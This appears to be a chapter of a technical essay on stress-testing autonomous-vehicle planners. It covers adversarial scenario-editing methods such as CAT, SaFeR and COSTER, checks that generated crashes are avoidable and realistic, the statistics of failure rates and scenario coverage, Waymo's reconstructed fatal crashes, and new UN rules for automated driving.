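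The running example needs only a small edit. In the log, the oncoming car travels at 12 m/s and reaches the crossing point after 4.0 s, almost a second after the ego vehicle has cleared it. At 16 m/s (58 km/h) it arrives after 3.0 s, and the ego vehicle doesn't clear the point until 3.06 s. If both cars are 2 m wide, the overlap is longer, because the oncoming car reaches the ego vehicle's path at 2.94 s and the ego vehicle needs until 3.19 s to leave it. A planner that repeats the recorded turn now has a collision. A planner that yields doesn't, since braking at 3 m/s² stops the ego vehicle in 10.7 m and it has 20 m. Even after a full second's delay, it would stop about 30 cm short of the oncoming car's side. (This assumes that the third car reacts too, unlike in replay.)

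A useful edit must be plausible, meaning that somebody might really drive that way, and the ego vehicle must be able to avoid the collision. Driving at 58 km/h on a city street is plausible, and the stopping distance shows that the collision is avoidable. If the oncoming car instead swung across the centre line 5 m in front of the ego vehicle, the edit would fail both tests. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) identifies balancing failure exposure with plausibility as the central challenge for this kind of work.

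Plausibility also depends on when the edit begins. Many methods keep the first second of the log unchanged. If the oncoming car has to hold 12 m/s for that second, it can reach the ego vehicle in time only by accelerating at about 3.7 m/s², and it would be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on impact. A driver who accelerates that hard towards a junction is less plausible than one who was already going a little fast.

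### Choosing the worst of 32 predicted paths

Early methods used optimization to find dangerous traffic. STRIVE, published in 2022, gradually adjusts the traffic within a learned model of normal driving until the planner crashes, then looks for a path that would have avoided the crash. This takes two to three minutes per scene, which is acceptable for a test set but far too slow for training a planner on thousands of edited scenes.

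CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), the method that later work most often builds on, avoids the slow search by choosing from a short list of candidate paths. In *CAT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) loaded 500 Waymo scenarios with complex vehicle interactions into the MetaDrive simulator. In each scenario, CAT edits one vehicle, the opponent, which is labeled in Waymo's data as interacting with the ego vehicle. It keeps the first second of the log and replaces the opponent's path over the remaining eight seconds.

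The aim is to find the opponent path that is most probable given that a collision happens. Bayes' rule splits this probability into three factors that are easier to estimate:

P(opponent path, ego path | collision, first second) ∝ P(opponent path | first second) × P(ego path | opponent path, first second) × P(collision | both paths)

CAT estimates them as follows:

1. For the first factor, the traffic prior, a motion-prediction model called DenseTNT proposes 32 paths for the opponent and gives each a probability.
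2. For the second, the ego vehicle's response, CAT stores the planner's last five runs through the scenario, with the probability that the planner assigned to its own actions. A model of human drivers would be a poor substitute, because a planner in training doesn't drive like one.
3. For the third, the collision likelihood, CAT lays each of the 32 opponent paths over each of the five runs. If the two vehicles' boxes first overlap at step k, the value is 0.99ᵏ, and if they never overlap it is 0. The discount allows for predictions getting less certain with time.
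4. CAT multiplies the factors, adds up the results over the five runs, and gives the opponent the path with the highest total.

Suppose DenseTNT gives the oncoming car in the running example a probability of 0.6 for holding its speed, 0.05 for speeding up and 0.002 for swinging across the centre line, and that the five stored runs count equally. (These numbers are invented.) Holding speed hits none of the runs and scores 0. Speeding up hits four of the five after 20 steps and scores 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.033. Swinging across hits all five after 10 steps and scores 0.002 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.0018. CAT therefore chooses the path where the car speeds up. If that path had missed all five runs, CAT would have chosen the one where the car swings across, because the score ranks colliding paths by plausibility but sets no minimum.

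The second factor is the roughest of the three. It should describe how the planner responds to the new opponent path, but it is estimated from stored runs in which the planner was responding to earlier edits. If the planner brakes when the opponent speeds up, the predicted collision won't happen.

Zhang and colleagues tested the edits on 100 scenes with three ways of controlling the ego vehicle: replaying its recorded path, using an IDM controller, and using a planner that had learned by trial and error on Waymo scenarios. The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a crash.

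| | Recorded path | IDM | Trained planner | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited scenes | 0% | 34% | 14% | – |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153 s |
| CAT, one stored run | 91% | 71% | 62% | 0.7 s |
| CAT, five stored runs | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.3 s |

CAT caused about as many crashes as STRIVE in a fiftieth of the time. With only 100 scenes, the difference of a few points between their crash rates could be chance. The IDM driver crashed in a third of the unedited scenes (top row) because the replayed traffic didn't respond to it. The edits raised its crash rate by about 52 points, to 86%.

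CAT is mainly meant for training. Zhang and colleagues trained planners on 400 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 100. A planner trained on unedited scenes crashed in 19.9% of the unedited test scenes and 43.3% of the edited ones. A planner that faced new CAT edits throughout training crashed in 13.4% of the unedited scenes and 28.2% of the edited ones, and completed about as much of its route on unedited scenes (72%) as the first planner. Training on edits made once, against the recorded path, helped less, with crash rates of 17.2% and 37.0%. Training with hand-written attack rules also reduced crashes, but route completion fell to 62%, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the planner becoming too cautious.

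CAT edited the test scenes separately for each planner, so no two planners faced quite the same traffic. The comparison measures how well each planner handles an opponent tailored to it. Edits tailored to one planner can't be used to rank it against another, and neither can a hard set built from one planner's failures.

### Keeping a way out

Nothing in CAT's score reflects whether the ego vehicle could have escaped. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, add that as a limit on the opponent. Their traffic model resembles SMART. It describes a vehicle's next move as an acceleration and a turning rate, each in one of 63 steps, which gives 3,969 possible moves. Twice a second, SaFeR picks a move for the opponent:

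1. Keep only the 20 moves that the traffic model considers most likely.
2. For each, work out where the opponent would end up.
3. Use a second network to estimate whether the ego vehicle, driven as well as possible, could still avoid coming within 0.3 m of the opponent.
4. Among the moves that leave a way out, take the one that brings the opponent closest to the ego vehicle. If none does, take the move that the second network rates as nearest to safe.

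The second network learned from 300,000 simulated interactions, a third of them with an older attack generator controlling the opponent. In the running example, the ego vehicle can stop from 8 m/s in 4 m by braking at 8 m/s². It can therefore still avoid a collision by braking until its front is 5 m from the crossing point, which happens after about 1.9 s. If the network were accurate, the oncoming car could speed up until then.

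Cui and colleagues tested the result on 1,000 Waymo scenarios. They first counted collisions while the ego vehicle followed its recorded path. Then they had Diffusion Planner, the imitation planner from the previous section, drive the ego vehicle and counted the scenarios it solved. They also report both counts for four other generators.

| | Collides with the recorded path | Diffusion Planner solves it |
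|---|---|---|
| Adv-BMT | 92% | 32% |
| ReGentS | 73% | 51% |
| SAFE-SIM | 62% | 55% |
| FREA | 54% | 72% |
| SaFeR | 76% | 87% |
| SaFeR without the limit | 83% | 53% |

Removing the limit raised the collision rate by 7 points and cut the share of solved scenarios by 34 points, so the limit makes many more scenarios solvable while making them only slightly less dangerous. On 1,000 nuPlan scenarios, SaFeR also had the highest share of solved scenarios, at 80%.

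Cui and colleagues conclude that most of Adv-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable, but their test shows only that one planner, Diffusion Planner, failed to avoid them. A better planner might have succeeded. Diffusion Planner also drove the ego vehicle in part of the data that trained the limit, which gave SaFeR an advantage with this planner. The limit may also hide careless planning, because SaFeR stops closing in and moves the opponent towards safety once the ego vehicle has driven itself into a position it can't safely escape. A planner that hesitated at the junction until it was too late to stop could avoid a crash because the oncoming car backed off.

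### Building a scenario backwards from the collision

CAT and SaFeR both need a suitable vehicle nearby. If the oncoming car in the running example had started 150 m from the crossing point, it would need to average 50 m/s to arrive in time. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, avoid this by adding a new vehicle and starting from the crash. Their method, COSTER, works in five steps:

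1. Divide the lanes into short regions and train a model to estimate, for each region, how likely a vehicle is to be there, and at what speed and heading.
2. Find the moment in the scenario when the predicted speeds around the ego vehicle vary most. That moment becomes the time of the collision. (Kim and Choi cite research that links varied speeds to crash risk.)
3. Put a new vehicle in the likeliest region next to the ego vehicle at that moment, and slide it sideways or forwards until the two touch. This is the collision snapshot.
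4. Run time backwards. A second model, which learned from Waymo's data to reconstruct where vehicles came from, traces the new vehicle's path back to the start of the scenario and takes the surrounding traffic into account at every step.
5. Generate many such paths, group similar ones, and adjust one from each group so that a real car could drive it.

Adv-BMT had already simulated motion backwards in time from a crash, but it placed the new vehicle at random and always used the same collision time. Kim and Choi compared the methods on Waymo scenarios.

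| | Scenarios that yielded a collision | Collision rate | Added or edited vehicle left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 8.9% | 53.2% | 12.3% |
| Adv-BMT | 61.2% | 100% | 62.3% |
| COSTER | 74.1% | 100% | 10.2% |

The 100% collision rate is expected because the method starts with two cars touching, so the last column is more informative. When Kim and Choi combined Adv-BMT's random placement with their own backward model, 51.8% of the vehicles still left the road. With their placement and Adv-BMT's backward model, only 19.4% did. Most of the improvement therefore comes from choosing a sensible place for the crash.

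They also trained planners on 1,000 scenarios from each method and tested them on the 20% of Waymo scenarios that SafeShift scores as most dangerous. Planners trained on unedited scenarios crashed in 32% of these tests, compared with 22% for those trained on COSTER's scenarios and 38% for those trained on Adv-BMT's. Training on badly placed crashes can therefore be worse than training on none. Planners trained on CAT's scenarios crashed in 33%, about the same as those trained on unedited ones, although Zhang and colleagues had found a clear benefit when CAT kept producing new edits during training.

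Kim and Choi did not measure whether the collisions were avoidable. Working backwards from contact guarantees a collision with the recorded path, but not that the ego vehicle could see the other car in time to stop. Their training result suggests that many of the collisions were avoidable, since a planner would have little to learn from unavoidable ones. Before blaming a planner for a crash, a tester needs to check whether the planner could have avoided it in that scenario.

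### Edited scenes for planners that use cameras

When a planner works from camera images, the edited car also has to look right. *CriticalScenes* edits nuScenes recordings rebuilt in 3D with Gaussian splatting. The method picks a point that the ego vehicle will reach 5 to 15 seconds later. It then chooses a car in the rebuilt scene that the original cameras captured well enough from the angles that the edited scene will show, and plans a drivable path that brings that car to the chosen point at the same moment as the ego vehicle. For every threat, it also plans a way for the ego vehicle to avoid the collision, either by stopping or by swerving about 25 m before the conflict and later rejoining the route. The method discards scenarios where a car approaches head-on and no swerve is possible. It also leaves out cars that approach from behind, since the ego vehicle can do little about them.

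From 53 recordings, the method found a drivable path for the threat in 979 of 1,060 attempts. It kept a varied set of 259 for rendering, and 188 of those passed the final checks, which included a person looking at the images. Rebuilding a street takes about an hour, but each further scenario on that street takes about three minutes.

The developers further trained two camera-based planners on 100 of these scenarios and 100 ordinary ones. They then tested both planners on NeuroNCAP, a separate benchmark that rebuilds nuScenes streets with different software and puts a vehicle on a collision course with the ego vehicle. Each version of each planner drove 2,000 runs. The table gives collision rates by type of threat.

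| | Head-on | Stationary | From the side | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD after training | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive with extra paths, no training | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive after training | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

SparseDrive's collision rate nearly halved, while UniAD's hardly changed. The developers suggest, but didn't test, that the difference may come from how the planners choose a path. SparseDrive starts from a fixed list of 18 typical paths, to which the developers added nine taken from the planned escapes. UniAD has no such list. Adding the nine paths without training made SparseDrive slightly worse, so the gain came from the training.

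UniAD's result is another reason to be wary of open-loop scores. On 20 edited scenes kept back for testing, the average distance between its path and the planned escape path, measured three seconds ahead, fell from 16.8 m to 2.0 m after training. In closed loop, it still crashed in two out of three runs.

SparseDrive's gain is probably somewhat overstated. The developers report the version from after two of five rounds of training, when they found that closed-loop performance peaked. If they found that peak on NeuroNCAP, the only closed-loop test they describe, they used the same test to choose the version and to score it. The training also moved SparseDrive's path farther from the human's on ordinary nuScenes driving, to 1.62 m after three seconds, compared with 0.95 m before.

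### Was the crash avoidable?

To establish that a crash is avoidable, CriticalScenes plans an escape, while SaFeR relies on a network's estimate and then on one planner's success. A third option is to replace the planner with a model of a careful driver and check whether that driver would have crashed too.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, base their test on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and defines how a careful and competent driver would respond. They replay the generated crash with the opponent's path unchanged. The ego vehicle follows its original route, but a careful-driver model controls its brakes, with a reaction delay and a limit on how fast braking can build up. If the model avoids the collision, they attribute the crash to the planner. The table shows the share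 of crashes on nuScenes that each of three careful-driver models avoided.

| | UN fuzzy safety model | Japanese driver model | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Rule-based interception, inspired by CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| CARS, their own generator | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |

By this standard, more than nine in ten of STRIVE's crashes provide no evidence about the planner. The second row describes a modified version of CAT, in which Xiao and colleagues replaced the learned paths with simple curves aimed at the ego vehicle. In that row, the share ranges from 15% to 36% depending on the choice of careful driver.

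CARS has an advantage here because it is designed to produce crashes that a careful driver would avoid. Its share of avoidable crashes stayed high when Xiao and colleagues swapped in planners that it hadn't trained against (86% and 88% under the UN model), but fell to 58% on a German roundabout. Part of the reason is that the careful-driver models can only brake, so the test counts a crash as unavoidable even where a real driver would steer away.

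*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* uses a stricter definition. The ego vehicle must keep to its original motion until 0.6 s after the threat becomes visible, to allow for reaction time. From then on, there must be a path it can take that stays on the road and avoids all collisions except being hit from behind. This rules out escapes that work only if the ego vehicle brakes before the threat is visible. Code separate from the generator checks whether each scenario meets the definition.

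The generator makes the smallest change to a scene that creates the threat. In the running example, the oncoming car would hit the ego vehicle on its recorded path at any steady speed between about 14.8 and 22.5 m/s, so the smallest change is to 14.8 m/s (53 km/h). Small changes keep scenarios believable but can make them too easy. In the 284 valid scenarios from 400 attempts, braking in lane always avoided the crash and never needed more than 2.0 m/s². In scenarios where the car ahead brakes, the typical requirement was 0.5 m/s², about the same as lifting off the accelerator.

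The developers then had the car ahead brake to a standstill and required that, by the time the ego vehicle may respond, it must already need to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind that car. The median deceleration needed to avoid contact within the scenario rose to 2.0 m/s², and the number of valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 out of 100. A tester can therefore set the difficulty directly, but harder settings yield fewer usable scenarios.

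### Why success rates from different papers don't compare

Papers often lead with the share of scenarios in which the edited vehicle caused a crash, but this figure means little outside its own paper, as the results for CAT show. Zhang and colleagues found that CAT caused a crash in 91% of scenes when tested against a car following its recorded path. A later study of Waymo scenarios, *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found that a car following its recorded path got through 18% of CAT's edits safely, which puts the crash rate at about 82%. Kim and Choi measured 53%.

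These papers started from different scenarios. Zhang and colleagues used scenes that Waymo had labelled for an interaction with the ego vehicle, so a suitable opponent was always nearby. Kim and Choi found that CAT could generate a workable collision in only about 9% of their scenarios. Results also depend on what controls the ego vehicle, as CAT's table shows, and on whether the rate counts all scenarios or only those the generator could use.

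Definitions of realism and avoidability differ just as much:

| | Danger | Realism | Avoidability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | crashes with three drivers | paths from a prediction model, checked by eye | not measured |
| SaFeR | crashes with the recorded path | speeds and accelerations compared with the log | share that Diffusion Planner solves |
| COSTER | crashes with the recorded path | the same, plus leaving the road | not measured |
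| CriticalScenes | crashes by the planner on a separate benchmark | drivable path, recognisable car, human check | a planned escape for each scenario |
| CARS | crashes by the planner | share of time steps beyond physical limits | careful-driver models |

Generators that score higher on one metric often score lower on another. Cui and colleagues show this with SaFeR by varying how many likely moves the opponent may choose from. With 10 moves, the opponent hit the recorded path in only 20% of scenarios, and Diffusion Planner solved 90%. The planner would solve even more scenarios if the generator changed nothing, so a high solution rate means little without a high collision rate. Increasing the number of moves from 20 to 50 raised collisions only from 76% to 79%, but tripled the gap between the opponent's speeds and those in the log.

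The usual realism score compares the edited vehicle's speeds and accelerations with those of ordinary traffic. A car that drives smoothly through a red light into the ego vehicle therefore scores higher than one whose driver sees the danger and brakes hard, as people do before real crashes.

### Would anyone drive like that?

The main objection to edited scenarios is that the edited road users behave as no real driver would. The best evidence for this comes from *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which compares generated crashes with real ones reconstructed from a large US study of everyday driving. In the real crashes, drivers braked increasingly hard as the impact approached. In crashes generated by STRIVE and by LD-Scene, a newer method, drivers mostly kept accelerating and made hardly any emergency response.

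Tests in which another driver behaves strangely can still reveal faults in a planner. Some people do drive recklessly, and if a careful driver could have avoided the crash, a planner that didn't has a fault, whatever the other driver was thinking. But a planner's response to strange behaviour may not predict its response to normal behaviour. It could pass these tests by treating every oncoming car as an attacker. This happened in CAT's training results, where hand-written attacks produced a planner that crashed less but completed a tenth less of its route.

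Another reply is to imitate real crashes. Stoler and colleagues took about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents, kept 144 in which the crash was avoidable and informative, and extracted the paths of the 385 road users. They used these paths and a much larger set of ordinary Waymo driving to train a model that measures how similar a path is to real unsafe behaviour. They then took the six of CAT's 32 candidate paths for the opponent that came closest to the ego vehicle, and used the model to choose one. The ego vehicle's recorded path avoided a collision in 49% of the edited scenarios, up from 18%, so the opponents were much less aggressive.

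They report that planners trained on the new edits had success rates 9.2% higher on average, in relative terms, than those trained on the old ones. The average rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL, a later method whose opponent reacts as it drives. Crash rates barely changed, and the gain came mostly from planners leaving the road less often. This is modest evidence that training against realistic opponents produces better planners, because each method had only four training runs and results differed by several points between runs.

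CrashSim, a generator built by Peng and colleagues, models its scenarios on real crashes. An AI model that reads images and text picks a type of crash that could happen in a recorded scene, guided by US statistics on how common each type is. The system then finds a similar real crash in a small library and steers a traffic model to reproduce its timing, including when the driver notices the danger and brakes. The resulting crashes matched real ones more closely than STRIVE's and LD-Scene's did in braking, reaction times and the mix of crash types. Some of that match is built in, because the statistics and crash library that guided CrashSim were also the standard for comparison. The results still show that a generator can reproduce late braking, which the other two left out.

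The most direct way to check whether a scenario is plausible is to ask people. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) had 30 licensed drivers rate the plausibility of 40 generated scenes, which averaged 4.8 out of 5. Those scenes came from scripts, but the same survey would work for edited recordings. It tests whether drivers think a scene could happen, so a scene can score well even if it rarely happens.

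### Preparing edited scenarios for a test

A tester who wants to compare planners should edit the scenarios against the recorded path or a reference planner that is not being compared, and then test every planner on the same edited scenarios.

Each edited scenario then needs a check that the collision is avoidable. In a simple check, the ego vehicle continues as recorded until the threat is visible, then brakes after a reaction time of 0.6 to 1 s. If braking fails, the tester should also try steering before discarding the scenario. Recording how much braking or steering the easiest escape needs is useful, because a set of scenarios in which 0.5 m/s² is always enough will hardly distinguish between planners.

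Testers can check whether an edit is plausible by comparing it with the archive. An edited car travelling at 16 m/s is plausible if other cars on the same road sometimes travel at that speed. If the car has to accelerate from 12 to 20 m/s within about two seconds, a tester should find a real example before keeping the edit. Watching a sample of the edits will catch problems that don't show up in speeds and accelerations, such as a driver who ignores a queue or steers towards the ego vehicle for no reason.

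Finally, every planner should also drive the unedited version of each scenario, with the same kind of traffic. An edit has revealed a new failure only if the planner passes the unedited version and fails the edited one.

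## What a stress-test result says about safety on the road

A planner's failure rate on hard scenarios depends on the tester's choice of scenarios as well as on the planner, so it is not a crash rate for the road. A planner that has an at-fault collision in 2.6% of its runs on one stress-test set would have a higher rate on a harder set. To judge safety on the road, the tester also has to know how common such scenarios are and how the planner does in all the others.

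### From a failure rate to a road rate

If a tester sorts all driving into groups, such as unprotected left turns, merges and steady lane following, the rate on the road is

road rate = sum over all groups of (share of driving × failure rate in the group)

A stress test gives the failure rate for one or two groups, but the remaining terms can matter more, as this example with invented numbers shows. Each rate is per nine-second piece of driving.

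| Group | Share of driving | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected left turns | 1% | 2% | 0.020% |
| Other crossings and merges | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Everything else | 90% | no failures in 1,000 runs | 0 to 0.27% |

The range in the last row comes from a rule of thumb. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which here is 0.3%. Ordinary driving's contribution to the road rate might therefore be anywhere from zero to four times that of the two hard groups together. The tester would need more than 4,000 ordinary runs without a failure to bring the upper limit of that contribution down to the hard groups' level.

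Each scenario type's share of real driving is also hard to find. Because Waymo selected its motion dataset for interactions, the dataset's proportion of left turns doesn't match the proportion on the road. Xu and colleagues give a share for the rare events in Waymo's end-to-end dataset, 0.03% of the miles searched, but that dataset has no tracks to replay. A planner's driving style can also change these shares. For example, a planner that waits for very long gaps will spend more of its time at junctions with impatient drivers behind it.

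The share of an edited scenario has to be estimated. If a tester speeds up the oncoming car in the running example from 12 to 16 m/s, the formula requires an estimate of how often cars come through such junctions at 16 m/s while someone is turning.

Taken literally, collision rates in simulation are far higher than those on the road. The best planners that Cornelisse and colleagues trained had an at-fault collision in about 0.7% of random nine-second scenarios, or roughly one every 21 minutes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that American drivers have a police-reported collision about once every half a million miles, which is once every 20,000 hours at 25 mph.

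This doesn't mean the planner drives fifty thousand times worse than people do, because Waymo chose the scenarios for their interactions, and many of the simulated collisions would have been too mild for anyone to call the police. Rounding in the simulator can also cause collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the recorded drivers' motion and found no collisions, but when they rounded the motion to a fixed grid of steps, which moved the paths by about 10 cm on average, 0.4% of the runs ended in one.

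### Most failures are outside the hard set

Cornelisse and colleagues scored the same planners on random and on hard scenarios, so their figures allow two calculations they don't make. The first shows how many of a planner's failures the hard set contains.

The 200 scenarios with the most path crossings make up 2% of the pool of 10,000. The planner trained with 30 minutes of human driving had an at-fault collision in 2.6% of its runs on these 200 and in 0.7% of its runs on the whole pool. If it drives each scenario once, that is about 5 failures in the hard set and about 70 in the pool, so the hard set contains only about 7% of the failures. Fixing those 5 and changing nothing else would lower the overall rate from 0.70% to 0.65%.

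Both failure rates are uncertain, and the published error on the overall rate of 0.7% is 0.3 percentage points. But even if the overall rate were 0.4% and the rate on the hard set were 3.7%, less than a fifth of the failures would be in the hard set.

The hard set is still a good place to look for faults, because a run on it is nearly four times as likely to fail as a run on a random scenario. It helps much less with estimating the overall failure rate. The most efficient way to estimate that rate is to divide the runs among groups of scenarios in proportion to each group's share of driving multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate. By that formula, the hardest 2% of these scenarios should get only about 4% of the runs.

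### Error bars on a small hard set

The second calculation concerns the standard error of the 2.6% failure rate, published as 0.4 points. The planner drove each of the 200 scenarios ten times. For n independent runs, a failure rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 2.6% is 0.36 points if n is 2,000 and 1.1 points if n is 200. The other rows of the same table also fit n = 2,000. For example, a weak planner that failed 46.2% of its runs has a published error of 1.1 points, whereas n = 200 would give 3.5.

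Ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, because they share the same map, starting positions and replayed traffic. A failure rate of 2.6% over 2,000 runs, ten for each of 200 scenarios, means 52 failures. They could come from 52 scenarios that each went wrong once, or from five that went wrong every time and a sixth that went wrong twice. In the second case, the result depends on six scenarios, and a different choice of 200 could easily have included three or ten like them.

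If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the standard error for ten runs each grows by a factor of √(1 + 9ρ):

| Correlation between runs | Standard error on 2.6% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 points |
| 0.2 | 0.60 points |
| 0.5 | 0.83 points |
| 1 | 1.1 points |

Cornelisse and colleagues don't report the correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero. For example, if a replayed car cuts in too sharply to avoid, nearly every run of that scene will fail.

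Correlation between runs of the same scenario affects how reliable the comparisons between planners are. Plain self-play failed 4.9% of the hard runs, 2.3 percentage points more than the planner that used 30 minutes of human driving. If the runs are independent, that gap is almost four standard errors. If runs of the same scenario always have the same outcome, the gap is only 1.2 standard errors and could be due to chance. Since both planners drove the same 200 scenarios, a fairer check would count the scenarios in which one failed more often than the other, but the published averages are not detailed enough for that.

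A tester needs about 1,800 distinct scenarios for each version of a planner, or somewhat fewer with the paired comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has halved from 2.6% to 1.3%. If a planner has no failures in 200 scenarios, its true failure rate could still be 1.5%.

### Are the groups complete?

The formula for the road rate is only right if the groups cover all driving. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, developed a way to check this against recordings:

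1. Write a logical rule for each feature of a scene. For example, a car is driving through a junction if the map marks its road as a junction in at least 80% of the time steps.
2. Arrange the features in a tree, so that each appears only where it can occur. Lane changes, for example, belong under roads with several lanes. At each branching point, state whether a scene has exactly one of the branches or can have several.
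3. Calculate from the tree how many combinations of features are possible. Each combination is a class.
4. Sort every piece of recorded driving into its class, and divide the number of classes seen by the number possible.

Three yes-or-no features at a T-junction (whether the ego vehicle turns left, whether there is oncoming traffic and whether a pedestrian crosses) give eight classes. A single recording covers one of them, or 12.5%.

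One study measured how many classes of driving situation appeared in 100 five-minute runs of the CARLA simulator, each with up to 200 vehicles. Treating every vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle gave 113,767 pieces of driving, or 1,104 hours. A small classification tree with only road layouts and signs reached full coverage after about 12,000 pieces. The complete tree, which also included traffic, pedestrians, weather and time of day, reached 26%, with 3,702 classes never seen. More hours would raise coverage only slowly, because most driving repeats the same few classes. In a middle-sized tree, 15 of the 175 classes seen accounted for three quarters of the pieces.

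The 26% is probably too pessimistic, because the tree counts some combinations that can't occur. The method lists the pairs of features that never appeared together, but someone has to decide which of them matter. Overtaking at a red light was missing, which matters little, but so was heavy traffic at a stop sign, which is common on real roads.

Coverage of 100% can overstate how thoroughly the planner was tested, because one example is enough to cover a class. In the running example, a recording with the oncoming car 48 m away covers "left turn with oncoming traffic", although the planner might fail when the car is 35 m away. A tester also needs a spread of distances and speeds within each class.

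The share of classes covered also differs from the share of driving covered, which is the one the formula needs. By the standard Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next piece of driving belongs to a class not yet seen is roughly the number of classes seen exactly once, divided by the number of pieces seen so far. If 40 classes each appeared exactly once in 20,000 pieces, about 0.2% of further driving by the same fleet on the same roads would belong to unseen classes.

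None of this accounts for features that nobody thought to put in the tree. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers and knew of no way to completely define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work.

Some situations are also missing from every log, however long:

- Situations that the new planner would create, for example by stopping halfway through turns.
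- People and objects that the sensors never detected, such as the child behind the parked van.
- Faults in the car itself, such as a camera that cuts out in the middle of a turn.
- Weather and places that the recording fleet avoided.
- Changes in other people's behaviour. Pedestrians may learn that driverless cars always stop for them, and then step out more readily than the pedestrians in older recordings.

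### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

Developers can also start from real crashes instead of searching ordinary driving for near misses. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a ride service. They then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected action caused the conflict. It avoided 82% when it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react.

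The 100% result in the initiator's role is less impressive than it sounds. For example, any planner that stops at red lights will avoid a crash that the initiator caused by running one. The responder's role is the harder test, but the 82% result there needs a baseline, since many of the drivers in the real crashes were impaired.

The second study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, dates from 2022, although SAE, an engineering society, scheduled it for publication in April 2026. It compares Waymo's software with a model called NIEON, which stands for a "non-impaired" driver with "eyes on the conflict". The model brakes and steers like a sober person who is always watching the danger, and Scanlon and colleagues note that no human is that consistent. In each simulation, the model starts from the speed and position that Waymo's software had reached when the conflict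 began. The comparison therefore covers only the emergency reaction, not whether a careful person would have got into the conflict at all.

They left out crashes in which the software's car was hit from behind, which left 16 conflicts.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software avoided two more crashes than the model. If they were equally good, both of those events would still favour the software one time in four. The injury result is stronger evidence, because the software had the lower injury risk in every event, including the six crashes the model did not avoid. Sixteen conflicts from one suburb are still a small sample. The software is also years old, and Waymo built the software, the benchmark and the simulation.

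The choice of crashes also favours the software. Human drivers failed in every case, so the comparison with the original drivers has the same bias as a hard set built from one planner's failures. The set can't include crashes that only a computer would cause.

NIEON was meant to improve on models with a fixed reaction time, such as those in UN Regulation 157. Scanlon and colleagues argue that people react faster in some situations than in others, and that it is often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. In the edited version of the running example, a driver who takes 1 s to react stops about 30 cm short of the oncoming car, but one who takes 1.1 s hits it. Whether the crash counts as avoidable therefore depends on a 0.1 s difference in reaction time, which nobody can measure in a real conflict.

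Waymo (2026) has since replaced this benchmark with a model called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology and published in *Nature Communications*. The model is based on active inference, a theory that people act to keep events close to what they expect. Waymo uses ReD to judge how well its cars avoid crashes.

### Does the simulator predict the road?

The direct way to validate a simulated test would be to score several versions of the same software in simulation and compare the scores with the versions' crash rates on the road. This is nearly impossible for serious crashes. If human drivers have one police-reported collision per half a million miles, a new version would have to drive about 1.5 million miles without one to show that it was no worse, and developers change their software well before it has driven that far. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is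 an open question whether their own results transfer to the road.

Waymo's own figures for 2019 combine evidence from the road and from simulation. Over 6.1 million miles of automated driving, Waymo counted 47 contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 only in simulation. All 47 carried a low risk of injury, so they give little information about the fatal crashes in the reconstructions.

Crash counts also depend on how minor a contact counts as a crash. Waymo says on its safety page that 43% of the crashes it had to report to the US government changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and that nobody can yet reliably estimate the human rate for crashes that light. Among the simulated at-fault collisions of the planner with human driving data, only about 4% were below 1 mph. The planners and counting rules differ, so this gap doesn't prove that either figure is wrong, but a simulated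 collision rate and a reported crash rate shouldn't be compared unless both use the same lower limit on severity.

### What regulators and standards bodies require

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

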